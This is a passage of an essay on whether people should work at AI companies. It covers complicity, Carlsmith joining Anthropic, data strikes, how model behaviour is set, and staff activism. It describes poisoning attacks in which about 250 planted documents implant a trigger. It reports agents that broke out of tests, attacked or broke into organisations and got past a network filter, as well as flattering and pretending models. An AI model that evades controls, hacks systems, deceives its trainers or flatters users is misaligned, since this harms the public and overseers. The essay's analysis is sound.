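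*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, writes their account of blame as a formula:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × P)

B is how bad the wrong is. C is the size of the contribution, which is larger if the wrong could not have happened without it, if it led more directly to the harm, or if nobody can reverse it. P is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. R is her responsibility, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew or should have known that she was contributing to something wrong.

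Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows how they combine. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery, but R is zero, so he bears no blame. Disliking the wrongdoer's aims is a weaker excuse, because it removes only the second term.

Lepora and Goodin think that complicity in a wrong may be the best choice in a bad situation, though they would still call the lesser evil an evil. According to the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, they set the threshold for complicity low so that people recognise early that they have "a case to answer". The reviewer expects some readers to find Lepora and Goodin's position too permissive, because they would rule out working with certain regimes or industries. George would probably agree with those readers about weapons laboratories.

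### From alignment researcher to unwilling user

To apply the formula to AI, we have to specify the wrong. Suppose it is exposing everyone to a serious risk of catastrophe without their agreement. The judgements in the table are rough and would change for a different wrong.

| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | High: chose the job and knows the danger | Moderate: makes models more useful and the company more trusted | Low: wants to reduce the risk |
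| Pretraining engineer | High, if she knows the danger | Large and direct | Higher: wants more powerful models soon |
| Paying user | Varies: pays freely but may know little | Tiny, and ends when she cancels | Usually none |
| Unwilling user | Little or none | Tiny | None |

An alignment researcher can cite the good her safety work does when she explains why contributing was the best thing she could do, but the formula does not subtract that good. How strong her justification is depends on what she achieves and on the objection she is answering. For example, research on preventing human extinction does not address an illustrator's complaint that Anthropic used her pictures without permission.

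An engineer who works on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, may be more than complicit. The guide to Lepora and Goodin counts consultants as partners in the wrong when they customise and install a database that an oppressive regime uses to track innocent people. If the wrong is building a dangerous model, the engineer is a partner too, because she helps build it. Although she could fairly reply that nobody at the company plans a catastrophe, they do plan to take the risk of one.

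Philosophers disagree about whether a paying user is complicit in a company's wrongdoing. Lepora and Goodin would not call her complicit if her subscription could not possibly affect what the company does. In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Brian Lawson (2013) develops an idea of Christopher Kutz's and argues that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly take part in it, whether or not they make a difference. On Lawson's view, a subscriber who believes the company is doing wrong cannot excuse herself on the grounds that her fee is small.

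Unwilling users are easier to excuse. The professor who could not pay his taxes without letting Google track him had no real choice. The social media coordinator who used ChatGPT to keep up with her workload had a little more choice, since she could have looked for another job, and so she bears a slight degree of responsibility.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith separates the question of whether Anthropic does more good than harm from whether he should work there. He hesitantly concludes that it does more good, mainly because a leading AI company can do useful things that others cannot easily do, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing the results. He is wary of counting on Anthropic to do good when it would cost the company a lot of money.

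But Carlsmith says this answer is not "a decisive crux" for his own choice. A new employee generally strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company will probably add to the harm. But a particular job can reduce it, and Carlsmith thinks the work of some safety researchers he knows is good, even though they are at organisations he considers worse than Anthropic.

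He also accepts that a job might do good and still be wrong to take. He has a fairly strong intuition that it is right for some people to work at AI companies, and names Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic as examples. He does not argue the point in full, and says it depends on the intuition being reliable. The intuition is weak support for such an important step in the argument, because people rarely feel that their acquaintances' careers are wrong.

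His harshest judgement is that no private company should be able to expose all of humanity to such a danger. Ideally, he writes, no single government should be able to either. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will help cause human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly.

These views are consistent. Someone who wants to abolish nuclear weapons could reasonably take a job guarding warheads in the meantime. But the guard does not make the warheads more powerful, while safety staff may make Anthropic's models more useful and easier to sell.

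Lepora and Goodin's account helps to show what Carlsmith has to justify. Anthropic's staff can be complicit only if the company does something wrong, but a company can do more good than harm and still wrong people by exposing them to a danger they never accepted. Carlsmith's own statement about private companies suggests that Anthropic does this, and he spends much of his essay trying to justify working there anyway.

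### Readers who drew the opposite conclusion

One reader commented that Carlsmith's essay fully justified not working at Anthropic, though he had concluded the opposite. The reader thought Carlsmith was contorting his reasoning to defend a job he knew, deep down, was unconscionable. Another commenter replied that Carlsmith probably just disagreed with the reader about how strong the objections were compared with his answers. This commenter was inclined to agree with Carlsmith and said they had no personal stake.

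The reply answers the accusation of bad faith, because an author can set out strong objections to his own choice without conceding them, and it would be odd to fault him for stating them well. But the reply does not show that Carlsmith weighed those objections correctly.

The critic then argued, more persuasively, that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty or making the case for one to academics. Carlsmith does discuss restraining AI development from outside, but he says little about what he personally could have achieved there. He writes that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but declines to explain his thinking. He may have had good private reasons, but readers cannot check the comparison that matters most to his decision.

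### Lending the company credibility

When a respected critic of AI companies joins one, the public may conclude that the company is safer than he believes. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly to prevent this. He admits that his choice is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, since he would be less comfortable at some of its competitors. But he doesn't consider it his job to defend the company. He is more worried about AI escaping human control than he thinks is typical at Anthropic, and he might push harder for regulation.

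That is a good answer for people who read the essay. But a politician who hears only that Anthropic employs philosophers who worry about extinction may be more reassured than Carlsmith would like. His frankness could even add to the reassurance, because a company that employs open critics looks, and to some extent is, more trustworthy.

A "safety" job title can also mislead the people who take the job. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a forum user called Eevee (2023) asked members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, not to judge people for taking safety jobs at these companies. Eevee argued that outsiders seldom know someone's reasons. Another user, Habryka, replied that a company can easily call a job "AI safety" when the job's main result is more revenue to spend on larger models. If that is right, researchers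 need candid criticism from outside the company, even when they have not asked for it.

### Colleagues, salary and shares

People who join a company to change it may adopt its views instead. 80,000 Hours warns that employees can come to take the risks less seriously because of the people around them, without having heard a better argument. Pay can also keep some of them there longer than they think they should stay, because it often rewards staying, at least in the first few years.

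80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends and savings outside the company and being ready to quit. It also advises people to notice if their job changes, since it has heard of companies steering applicants for safety roles towards other work. It discloses that its position is not entirely independent, because a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

Carlsmith published his main views on AI before he joined, so outsiders can at least see whether those views change. He refuses to promise that they won't, because his colleagues might persuade him with good arguments. This is reasonable, but it is hard for someone inside a company to tell whether an argument persuades them because it is good or because its conclusion is comfortable.

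Shares create a more obvious conflict of interest, and Carlsmith chose to accept his for now. An Anthropic employee who also holds shares wrote that friends and a secure, prestigious job probably biased them far more than the shares did. Another commenter objected that people do not notice everything that influences them. Inside the company, owning shares may make an employee more persuasive when he argues for an expensive safety measure, because it would cost him money too.

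### Freedom to speak

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their equity. Those who signed could not reveal that they had. OpenAI stopped after a public outcry. Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements, which Carlsmith calls bad. He says the company has dropped them and no longer enforces the old ones. While these agreements were in force, outsiders could learn very little from a former employee's silence.

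Carlsmith negotiated terms for his writing before he started at Anthropic. The company must approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He plans to keep the company's communications staff informally updated. He says that if he can't write what he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

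These terms are generous, but Anthropic keeps control over the subject on which Carlsmith will have the most inside knowledge. He was also a well-known writer when he negotiated them, so a junior engineer might not get the same terms. Still, Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 while working at Anthropic, so its staff can evidently say alarming things about AI and keep their jobs.

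### What refusal is worth when it changes nothing

People who accuse objectors of self-indulgence usually assume that the refusal harms someone else. George's refusal might, because his rival would speed up the weapons research. But if a refusal changes nothing, it leaves nobody worse off, and the accusation fails. A novelist can simply follow her convictions and cancel her chatbot subscription if cancelling it would change nothing.

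80,000 Hours similarly sees a strong common-sense case against people doing a job they believe is harmful, even if someone else would certainly do it instead. Refusing can also have practical value later, because governments and independent testers may prefer to hire people who have never had a financial stake in the companies they examine.

If an objector thinks her refusal changes nothing, she can't also say that it holds the company to account. If she could do a lot of good inside the company, other people lose that good when she refuses, and she needs to believe that the work is wrong enough to justify their loss.

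### One objector and a profession

In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his argument, Williams dismisses the idea that George's choice might matter as an example to others, because George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds. Carlsmith's decision, by contrast, may influence others because 80,000 Hours includes his essay in its reading list for people deciding whether to work at a frontier AI company.

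Arguments that work for one person can also fail when many people use them. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defends taking a job that advances AI in order to learn skills for safety work later. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only one part in 6,000. But if 600 people acted on this argument, they would enlarge it by a tenth. The adviser says the argument does not apply to large organisations, and it should not apply to a profession either.

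A profession can also refuse collectively, which George cannot do alone. If every qualified chemist refused to work on weapons, the older man could no longer say that a rival would take the job. AI researchers are a long way from such an agreement, because many of them think their work is good. A rule against working for AI companies at all would also keep out people like Hubinger, who are there to find the dangers. A rule against training more powerful models until outside experts judged it safe would let them stay, and more researchers might accept it.

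## How a model's behaviour is set, and who has a hand in it

Objectors often hear that if they stay out of AI, other people will decide how it behaves. How much influence they would give up depends on how a company sets a model's behaviour. When someone asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong, for example, four steps influence whether it says yes or no, summarises the arguments on each side, or politely declines to answer.

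| Step | What happens | Who decides | What an outsider can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model learns to predict vast amounts of text | Company staff, who choose and filter the text | What she publishes, and whether she lets companies copy it |
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | Company staff, who instruct the raters | Her own ratings, as a hired rater or a user |
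| Model specification | A document describes how the model should behave | A few company staff | Her comments, or her votes if the company consults her |
| Deployment settings | Standing instructions and filters apply to each conversation | The company, and businesses that build on its model | The settings of her own account |

### Text that authors withhold

A model that has just been trained on text can continue an argument about abortion in the style of a bishop, a surgeon or an angry commenter, because the text included writing by all three. Companies gather much of this text with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but the file has no legal force.

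Website owners began shutting out AI developers in large numbers in 2023. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 websites whose pages appear in three large public collections of training text (*Consent in Crisis*, 2024). In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in those collections came from sites that completely shut out at least one major AI developer or web archive, and by April 2024 the share was 5–7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and news sites in that group had closed off nearly 45% of their text.

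Longpre and colleagues forecast that websites would close another 2–4% of all the text to AI crawlers by April 2025. The true figure may be higher, because in July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Cloudflare can block crawlers that ignore the instructions in a site's robots.txt file.

Many of these refusals were only partly effective. Owners of the leading sites in C4, a collection of web text, closed 25.9% of their text to OpenAI's crawlers but only 4.1% to Meta's. C4 dates from April 2019, so it still includes the text of a newspaper that closed its site to crawlers in 2023. *Data Leverage* (2020) points out that withholding data works much better if the law makes companies retrain their models regularly or delete old ones.

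### Whether withholding weakens a model

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) used a million ratings from 6,040 people to simulate what happens when users of a film recommendation service delete their data together. They measured the share of the films people liked that the system placed near the top of their lists.

With everyone's data, the system scored 77.4%. When a random 30% of users deleted their ratings but kept using the service, it scored 76.7%. Simply recommending the films with the best average ratings would have scored only 1.4 points below the full system, so the strike removed about half of what personalisation added. A strike by 37.5% of users made the system no better than a method from 1999. At Netflix, a 30% strike would have needed about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*.

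Strikes did less damage when the system had more data. With twenty times as many ratings, a 30% strike removed 37% of the benefit of personalisation, and most of that loss fell on the strikers, who no longer got personalised recommendations. Users who did not strike lost only 4.2% of their benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to weaken a chatbot by withholding text. A film service needs a customer's ratings to serve her well, but a chatbot can answer her without being trained on her essays. Withholding text can therefore weaken a chatbot only through the second, smaller effect, the loss to everyone else. That effect is probably smaller still for chatbots, because they are trained on far more data than any film service.

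Vincent and colleagues also simulated strikes by people with something in common. When half the women deleted their ratings, recommendations worsened about four times as much for the other women as for the men. The gap was even wider when horror fans went on strike. If language models behave similarly, a strike by religious writers would leave a chatbot just as fluent but worse at presenting religious arguments about abortion, because it would have to rely more on opponents' accounts of them. The loss might be small, since other people quote and summarise those arguments, but it would hurt the strikers' own side.

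Large publishers are in a stronger position than individual writers, because a model trained without recent journalism would have less information about recent events. A novelist may still block crawlers on principle, but if she wants her moral views to influence chatbots, she would do better to let crawlers copy her work.

### Text that a group plants

People can also change their data together instead of withholding it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large a group has to be for this to succeed. In the paper's model, a company trains a classifier, a system that sorts items into categories. Members of the group add a signal, such as an unusual character, to their own items and label those items with the category they want. They succeed if the classifier then puts other items with the signal in that category.

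Hardt and colleagues corrected part of their analysis in 2024. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, give the guaranteed minimum rate of success as:

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × P₀(X\*) × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε] / (1 − 2ε)

S(α) is the probability that the classifier puts an ordinary item in the target category once someone adds the signal to it, and α is the fraction of the training data that the group supplies. P₀ is the data as it would be without the group, and P₀(X\*) is the share of that data that already carries the signal. Δ is the largest lead that any other category has over the target among ordinary items with the signal. ε is how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one.

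Suppose the classifier is perfect, Δ is 0.5 and the group supplies 0.5% of the data. The group will succeed at least 90% of the time if one ordinary item in a thousand already carries the signal, but that guarantee drops to almost nothing if one in a hundred does. A small group can therefore succeed, but only with a signal that hardly anyone else uses.

Hardt and colleagues tested this with a small language model that tagged nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés with skills. The group inserted a rare type of dash every twenty words. When its members could also change the tags, they needed fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés to control the results. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés with the target skill, and even then they could get that skill onto the model's list but not reliably put it first.

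In later experiments with similar small models, such groups proved fragile. Karan and colleagues had some members make mistakes in following the instructions, such as using the wrong character, and in the worst cases success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group half the size did better if it made far fewer mistakes. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success fell from nearly 100% to about 25% when a second group pursued its own aim. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) notes that real campaigns usually consist of several separate groups, so tests with a single united group are too optimistic.

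Models that write text can be even easier to tamper with. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of several sizes and found that about 250 planted documents could make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model needed no more planted documents than the smallest, although it was trained on over twenty times as much text.

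None of this would help a group that wanted to change what chatbots say about abortion. People who ask about abortion use ordinary words that already appear on millions of pages, and an opposing group would organise too. A planted phrase works only when someone types it, and a company that noticed the phrase would treat it as an attack.

The group would also struggle to recruit. Hardt and colleagues suppose that each member gives up c to join, and that people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. A self-interested person then joins only if the group's success is worth more than c / (1 − γ). Everyone who uses a chatbot benefits from a better answer, so γ is close to 1 and the required success is too high to reach. Members would have to join out of conviction, as people do when they vote.

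### Raters and users

Training on human feedback shapes how a model usually answers. If raters prefer replies that call abortion a personal choice, the model will give more of them. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from American opinion polls to language models and compared the answers with those of 60 social groups. Models without feedback training came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models with such training came closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Those models are now old, so the study is poor evidence of what today's chatbots favour. But it suggests that the preferences of a few raters and the staff who instruct them can outweigh the opinions in the huge amount of text a model is trained on.

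Users also give feedback when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a person who refuses to use chatbots gives up this influence. It is unreliable, because the clicks can change a model's behaviour in ways that few users are likely to want. In April 2025 OpenAI made more use of these clicks in training ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said the clicks had probably weakened its main safeguard against flattery.

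*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises human feedback for relying on "opaque choices by crowdworkers". Thousands of separate ratings are harder for outsiders to dispute than a written principle.

### What a thousand Americans changed

Anthropic's method, called Constitutional AI, replaces many human ratings with written principles. The model compares possible answers against those principles, and training favours the answers that fit them better. In 2023 Anthropic let members of the public write the principles in an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers selected statements with wide support, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on the result.

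About half the ideas in the public's version matched Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on balanced information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version was about as capable and helpful as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and it showed less social bias. It was a research model, however, and the clearest effect on a product came in 2024, when Anthropic added a principle on respecting disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3 and credited this experiment.

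*Alignment as Jurisprudence* welcomes the experiment but objects that it lets the majority rule. Abortion raises a slightly different problem, because a vote that selects widely supported statements will favour "give both sides" over any actual answer. People who think abortion is murder, or that banning it is tyranny, may see that neutrality as a defeat.

The model also may not follow a principle that wins a vote. *C3AI* (2025) tested how well models trained in this way follow individual principles, and found that they did well with principles about what to avoid but struggled with those about what to do. This matters for public input because the public's principles more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

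### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 so that people could discuss the choices behind its models' behaviour (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that a year later the company consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 questions and explained the rankings, but did not comment on the document itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and on average people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

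That figure probably overstates agreement with the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which likely affected how it interpreted the rules. The company also chose the questions. Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so agreement on a question about abortion may well be lower than average.

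OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. Changes to the most fundamental rules were the least likely to be adopted. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The reviewers had some good reasons for caution. For example, a person judging a single political answer has no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign generated a million of them. But this left the company to decide what to do with the public's suggestions. The participants varied widely in how much they used AI, so a person who avoids chatbots could have had as much say as a daily user if OpenAI had recruited her.

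### Who wrote Claude's constitution

In the constitution it published on 21 January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions, such as the ethics of abortion, and generally not to volunteer its own opinion on them. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, wrote most of the text. Anthropic reports that Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and had a central role in revising it. Other staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models also contributed.

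Carlsmith had arrived only about two months earlier, so joining gave him a direct influence on Claude's instructions that no voter, rater or subscriber has had. It is harder to tell what he changed. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, reports that Richard Weiss, an outsider, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. Anthropic released that model the month Carlsmith started, so it evidently had such a document without him. Comparing that document with the new constitution would show what changed after he arrived, but not which changes were his.

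Weiss's discovery also let the public read Claude's instructions weeks before Anthropic published them. He needed access to Claude to do this, but he didn't need to work at Anthropic. Askell said at the time that Anthropic already intended to release the document, so Weiss probably affected the timing of the release more than the decision to release it.

Anthropic expects to keep revising the constitution and has made few promises about whom it will consult. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi wants it to commit to consulting at least Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to announce when it overrules either. This would be a useful check, but it would leave the public out. However, anyone may copy the constitution, because Anthropic gave up its copyright. A group that dislikes the section on contested questions could rewrite that section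 and train an open-weight model on its version.

### Instructions added after training

Companies can change a chatbot's answers without retraining it, by editing the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. In July 2025 xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction after an outcry. Training takes months and involves many people, but a few employees can make a change like this in an afternoon.

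Businesses that build on a model add their own instructions. A company that runs a debating app can have Claude argue only one side of the abortion question, within Anthropic's limits. A subscriber can ask for blunter answers or a particular point of view. These settings affect only the subscriber's own conversations, so someone who refuses to use chatbots gives up better answers for herself but no influence over what other people read.

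### Models that disobey their instructions

Even the staff who write a specification cannot be sure that the model will follow it. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* warns that Claude may not always live up to the document. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that its models had become much better at following the Model Spec but still had considerable room to improve.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith doubts his own job because most of the danger may come from disobedient AI. He gives two versions of this doubt. In the first, a rule against taking over the world is easy to write, and the hard part is building an AI that obeys rules at all. In the second, it is also hard to write a rule that a very capable AI could not twist, but companies are on course to fail first at making AI obey. He finds the first version more convincing.

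His main answer is that an obedient AI could also cause a disaster by giving people exactly what they ask for, as happened to King Midas. Much behaviour is neither clearly obedient nor clearly disobedient, and he thinks these cases may affect the risk of an AI takeover. He expects a specification's content to affect how well a model learns to obey it. The content could also reduce other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

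Carlsmith adds that specifications may matter in ways he cannot yet foresee, but one could say this about almost any work on AI. The link between content and obedience is a better reason, because researchers can test it. *C3AI* gives it some support by finding that models follow prohibitions better than positive instructions, which suggests that a rule's wording affects whether a model follows it. That study used current models, which are much less able to deceive their trainers than the AI that Carlsmith fears. A model that only pretended to accept its constitution could still give a balanced answer about abortion.

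## What company staff have changed by staying and by leaving

Few employees get to write part of a model's constitution, as Joe Carlsmith did. Those who want to change an AI company more often argue with managers, sign letters or resign. If none of these methods works, the argument against refusal loses its second premise, that taking part can change AI.

### Google's weapons pledge

Staff won their best-known victory at Google in 2018. Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding vehicles and other objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons,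 as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

Staff pressure most likely explains why Google gave up Maven. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The contract was also small, reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. Google gave up a much larger opportunity that October, when it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with its AI principles.

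The pledge lasted less than seven years, until Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post that pointed to global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. By May 2026 the Pentagon had approved Google's AI, among other systems, for its classified networks. Google's staff probably had less leverage by 2025, because the company had laid off thousands of people and had fired about 50 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

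Maven went ahead, and the software company Palantir took over much of the work. Employees who objected to building weapons technology themselves got what they wanted for several years, but any who wanted to stop the Pentagon from using AI at most delayed it.

### OpenAI's staff in 2023 and 2024

The OpenAI staff who got Sam Altman reinstated in November 2023 had much more power. When the directors dismissed him, saying publicly only that he was not "consistently candid" with them, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. They included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, who as a director had voted for the dismissal a few days earlier. Altman still runs the company.

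The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal had help that people trying to slow AI down would lack. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, so they could make the threat at little risk. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Investors wanted Altman back too, but most of them would oppose staff who threatened to resign unless OpenAI trained its models more slowly.

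Sutskever also led OpenAI's superalignment team with Jan Leike, and its history shows how much safety researchers could get from the company by staying. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* recounts. He also said his team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised share.

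NDTV says Sutskever also left over disagreements about safety research. But in his farewell message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI safely, so his reasons are less certain than Leike's.

Few safety researchers could expect a better position than these two had. One was a co-founder, and they had a public promise that included a specific figure, yet the team lasted ten months. A new recruit with neither advantage would have even less reason to rely on a company's assurances.

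The resignations may have achieved more than the promise did. Within two weeks of them, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on it at first but left that September, when it became a committee of directors with the power to delay a model's release. OpenAI was starting to train a new flagship model and might have wanted such a committee anyway. But it was also facing an outcry over agreements that kept former employees silent, and had good reason to show that somebody was still responsible for safety.

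### Anthropic's promise to pause

People who prefer to stay can point to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, based on the system American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level listed abilities that would make a model more dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections Anthropic had to have in place for a model that had them. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. Safety staff would then not have to win a new argument with the sales department each time a model did badly in a safety test.

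Outsiders also helped develop the commitments. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, a project at a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, for its help.

OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's example. The British government had also asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, which gave Anthropic's rivals another reason to do so. But that request alone is a weaker explanation for why both companies followed Anthropic in tying safeguards to dangerous abilities.

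The policy affected at least one product. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. There is no public sign that the company ever paused training because of the policy.

In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The promise had lasted about two years and five months, and Anthropic dropped it as the models were becoming powerful enough for it to matter.

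The change came up again that autumn, when the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about Anthropic and Dario Amodei answered him at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints much of the exchange. Calvin's list included the dropped promise, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on AI that does AI research. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary flexibility. He replied with a list of things Anthropic had done for safety at its own expense:

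- It helped to pass a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.
- Its filters against biological weapons also block many legitimate questions from biologists, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.
- It had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, while selected partners used them to repair security flaws. Amodei thinks this probably cost much of a lead of several months.

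The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, though the blogger suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. It is much weaker evidence about what employees can change. Somebody may have talked Amodei into holding Mythos back, or he may have wanted to from the start. When the chief executive already shares the safety staff's worries, outsiders can't tell whether he or the staff were responsible for a decision.

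Amodei also explained that he wants Anthropic at the frontier because he hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build AI responsibly and the others have to match it. He has learned that this works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier.

Zarkesh (2026) joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he says he believes that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he argues that if staff think their company is the most likely to do good, keeping it ahead looks like altruism, and almost any compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to justify. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities work,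 later aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to think that pushing it forward was desirable.

The history of the pause promise fits his account well. The staff who wrote the promise lost the part that would have required the greatest sacrifice, but their work was not necessarily wasted, since the testing, the filters and the rivals' policies outlasted the promise.

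### The staff letter and the summer's pauses

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, asked for tools to slow down automated AI development. Its more than 1,300 signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training, and Nolan writes that they did so partly in response to the growing alarm.

Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The companies paused while they investigated these incidents and improved their controls, and they would very likely have had to do so even if nobody had signed the letter. The letter may have made the pauses longer or easier to announce, but no public evidence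 shows that it did.

The pauses were also short and partial. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for somewhat longer. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best released model. The Press Trust of India reported that the company announced another pause in September, again after an incident, in which an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

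The letter's signatories wanted a way to slow down on purpose, before something went wrong, but by the end of the summer they had not got one.

### Coxon leaves and Christiano joins

Researchers Jacob Coxon and Paul Christiano both feared a catastrophe. In the second week of September, Coxon left Anthropic, while Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Reports differ on when Coxon announced his resignation. Nolan gives Monday, and Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives Tuesday, 8 September. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* puts the post late on Tuesday, when it was already Wednesday in Europe. Hiscott and Hendrycks' *AISN #81* (2026) gives the 9th. Christiano published his reasons for joining the OpenAI board on the 9th, in *Personal statement on joining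 the OpenAI board* (2026).

| | Coxon | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | Three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded a research nonprofit, advised the US government |
| View of the companies | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly | The industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable |
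| What he wants | Coordination, and perhaps a temporary halt to making models more capable | Better safeguards, slower development where necessary, published evidence, shared standards |
| Formal power after the move | None | Seats on the foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee |

### Coxon's warning

Coxon had chosen Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety and had been there only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he expected it to, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners, and he thought an excessive fear of OpenAI and China was helping to justify the hurry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate to the pressure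 it was under.

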